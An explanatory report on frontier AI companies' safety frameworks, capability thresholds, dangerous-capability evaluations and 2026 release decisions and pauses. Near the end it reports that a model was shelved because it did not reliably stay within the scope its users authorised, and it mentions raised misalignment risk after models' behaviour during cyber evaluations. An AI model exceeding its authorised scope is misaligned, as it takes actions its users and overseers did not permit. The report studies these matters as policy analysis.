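| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, harmful manipulation |
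| Consequence | Safeguards, plus a public report on risks every three to six months | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Tracked: early assessment and proportionate safeguards. Critical: fuller safeguards |

The same skill can have different consequences at different companies. A model that is very good at hacking can reach a formal capability level at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic also tests for hacking and restricts it, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

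Google DeepMind introduced the tracked levels in April 2026 to act before a model reached a critical level. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. An early trigger is a sensible answer to the weakness of rule-out tests, because the company can prepare safeguards while the evidence is still ambiguous.

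The companies also differ in how much they disclose. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief account of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which often left out the results. He found that Anthropic's card also left out some results. Both documents date from November 2025, and the comparison may not hold for newer models.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

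On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

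OpenAI released the model on 3 September anyway, with stronger protections. It had said that a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities first and that more defenders would get access later. The finding therefore changed what most customers could buy, but even the framework's highest level did not prevent the model's release.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of the ability to exploit security flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The perfect score means ExploitBench is already saturated. OpenAI did not say in its August announcement how much weight any single test carried.

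OpenAI declared the threshold crossed even though this committed it to costly safeguards, which is some evidence that the framework influences its decisions. However, a Critical rating also helps OpenAI advertise how powerful a model is, and after the July attack on Hugging Face, the company would have struggled to play down its models' hacking skills.

### Claude Opus 5.5: one threshold reached, the next not

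Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could enable a well-funded team to design and use a new weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic's main argument that Opus 5.5 did not qualify for CB-2 was a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so its conclusion about Opus 5.5 is uncertain too.

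Comparing each model with its predecessor can also hide a gradual rise. Suppose the threshold is 20 points above a model's current level and each new model scores 4 points higher than the last. Each differs only modestly from its predecessor, but the fifth new model reaches the threshold. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking for specific weaknesses, which would eventually disappear as models improved.

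The wording of the threshold matters as much as the tests. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. Critics saw this as a weakening, because an earlier version referred to significantly helping threat actors, while the new one is met only if a model can replace a rare specialist. The change mattered in June, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached CB-2. Anthropic may be right that specialists are the real bottleneck, but outsiders have little way to check.

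#### What the finding changed

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Organisations whose research the safeguards hinder can apply for an exemption, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles most cybersecurity tasks. Customers in these fields get a less useful product because of what the company found.

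In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company wanted to reduce false alarms but still barred risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer can thus change how a safeguard works in practice without changing its threshold or its tests.

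### Which tests recur

Developers most often name outside tests for questions with a clear right answer, such as whether an exploit works. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 documents.

| Risk | Outside tests | Company's own tests | What experts decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | VCT, which Anthropic used for Mythos 5 and OpenAI has used for earlier models | Anthropic's trials with people and its automated biology tasks | Whether the model can replace a rare specialist |
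| Cyberattacks | ExploitBench and ExploitGym, at both companies | OpenAI's internal evaluations of Astra | Whether the skills amount to the Critical level |
| Automated AI research | Testing by METR, for Anthropic | Anthropic's internal measures of acceleration | Whether AI caused any speed-up |
| Harmful manipulation | None in common | Anthropic's simulated influence campaign | What a saturated test means |
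| Misaligned behaviour | Some, such as the honesty test MASK | Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour | Overall level of risk |

Experts make the final decision in every row, and sometimes events outweigh the tests. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

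### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon spread without any buyer or law requiring it. It measures how long a task can take a skilled person if a model is to complete it half the time. METR gives models tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 25% of twelve-hour ones.

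In January 2026, METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to 20%. If the correction lowered the newer model's value by the full 20% and left the older model's unchanged, the doubling time would be about 130 days.

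Forecasters adopted the measure because they can extrapolate its trend. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used it in an April 2026 update. The UK's AI Security Institute discussed it in May, as did Anthropic in June, when it suggested that by 2027 AI systems might manage tasks that take people weeks. Hours are easy to understand, and the unit stays the same when METR replaces old tasks with new ones. METR is also not an AI developer, so companies can cite its figures without promoting a rival's test.

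When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates in May 2026, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer ones. Estimates at that length depend on few examples. If a model solved 7 of 10 very long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 35% to 93%, so METR could not tell whether the tasks were longer or shorter than the model's horizon.

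An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is also of little use for showing that a model is below a threshold, because the true value could be two days or two months. METR still tests models for developers by other means. It examined Mythos 5.1, and it was one of the outside evaluators of Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

### Are safety benchmarks reported as widely?

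Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for safety and fairness, is patchy. A buyer can therefore compare several models on coding or mathematics but often can't find results on the same safety benchmark for all of them.

Developers may still do much safety testing that such a survey misses. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, about 125 pages cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the model's behaviour, and only about 40 cover general capabilities. But much of the safety material comes from tests that Anthropic designed itself, while the capability chapter reports many public benchmarks that other companies also use. The gap between safety and capability benchmarks is therefore partly a difference in how easily results can be compared across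 companies.

Some of this is reasonable. Publishing questions about weapons could help someone build them, and a company's safeguards may need tests built for them. Commercial interest probably matters too, since a high coding score attracts customers in a way that a mediocre safety score does not. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz suggests that all the laboratories run one another's tests. This would make their results comparable without making the questions public, although each company would have to trust its rivals with its questions.

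### Do safety scores measure safety?

A benchmark with "safety" in its name may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested this across dozens of models. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores on many capability benchmarks into one number. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by this number.

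They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. For *n* models it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on capability and safety except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A buyer would learn little from that safety score beyond which models are generally more capable.

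Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capability for several popular benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. Other benchmarks, including some that measure bias or resistance to misuse, showed a weak or negative correlation. They recommend that designers check this correlation and favour tests whose scores do not rise with capability alone.

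One reply to Ren and colleagues is that a property can matter for safety even if more capable models have more of it. A model that understands medicine better may give fewer dangerous answers, which matters to a hospital whether or not the developer was working on safety. Their argument is therefore a stronger guide to funding research than to buying models.

Another reply is that scores on newer safety tests often do vary separately from capability. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, yet it gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often. In one test of coding and computer use, which Anthropic ran without the product's extra safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. However, it did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. These tests therefore do not all rank models by general ability.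 Two models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but Anthropic could calculate one from its past cards.

### From Seoul to the end of a pause pledge

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. GovAI counts 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, which is fewer than the 16 that signed in Seoul.

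Anthropic had already made a similar promise in its 2023 policy, which committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Later versions kept that unconditional commitment until version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026, dropped it (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

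Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and four others add 3 points each, for a total of 13. If the careful one pauses, the total falls to 12. The pause increases the total risk only if it leads the others to add more than a quarter of a point each, perhaps because they no longer benefit from the careful developer's research or example. Anthropic's argument depends on that indirect effect, which is hard to measure.

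#### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Anthropic makes no such promise for the situation that worries it most, in which a less careful rival is close behind. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

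"Highly capable" also covers only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that reached CB-2 would not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic has revised the research threshold twice since February. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally make the final decision on a risk report. If their main reason for going ahead is that rivals are creating similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve.

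GovAI gives the change qualified support. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than leaving promises in place that a company will not follow, but says the net effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right, because a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep offers limited protection, but people may still have chosen an employer or opposed a law because of it.

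Anthropic kept most, but not all, of the smaller promises in its first policy. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. It judged the risk minimal. The next version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six because, the company said, the shorter interval encouraged hurried work. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but it also shows that a developer can extend its own deadline after missing it.

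Anthropic's current policy adds more outside scrutiny, including a review about once a year of whether the company followed its main procedures. A risk report requires outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for a review.

### Delays without a pledge

Developers halted or delayed several projects in 2026, even though none of their frameworks clearly required it. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

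In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

If that report is right, a safety test determined whether a product went on sale. But the test, which measured behaviour, was private, and nobody outside the company can tell what score would have passed. The other delays mostly followed incidents, not results on public benchmarks. OpenAI was also facing a Senate inquiry by then, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as its own framework.

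These delays suggest that a company may slow down without a binding promise. They do not show that it would delay for long if a rival were about to overtake it, which is the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for changing its policy.

A shared agreement could help with that problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". To be confident that its rivals were also slowing down, a company would need to see their auditors' findings, and the auditors would need to apply similar tests.
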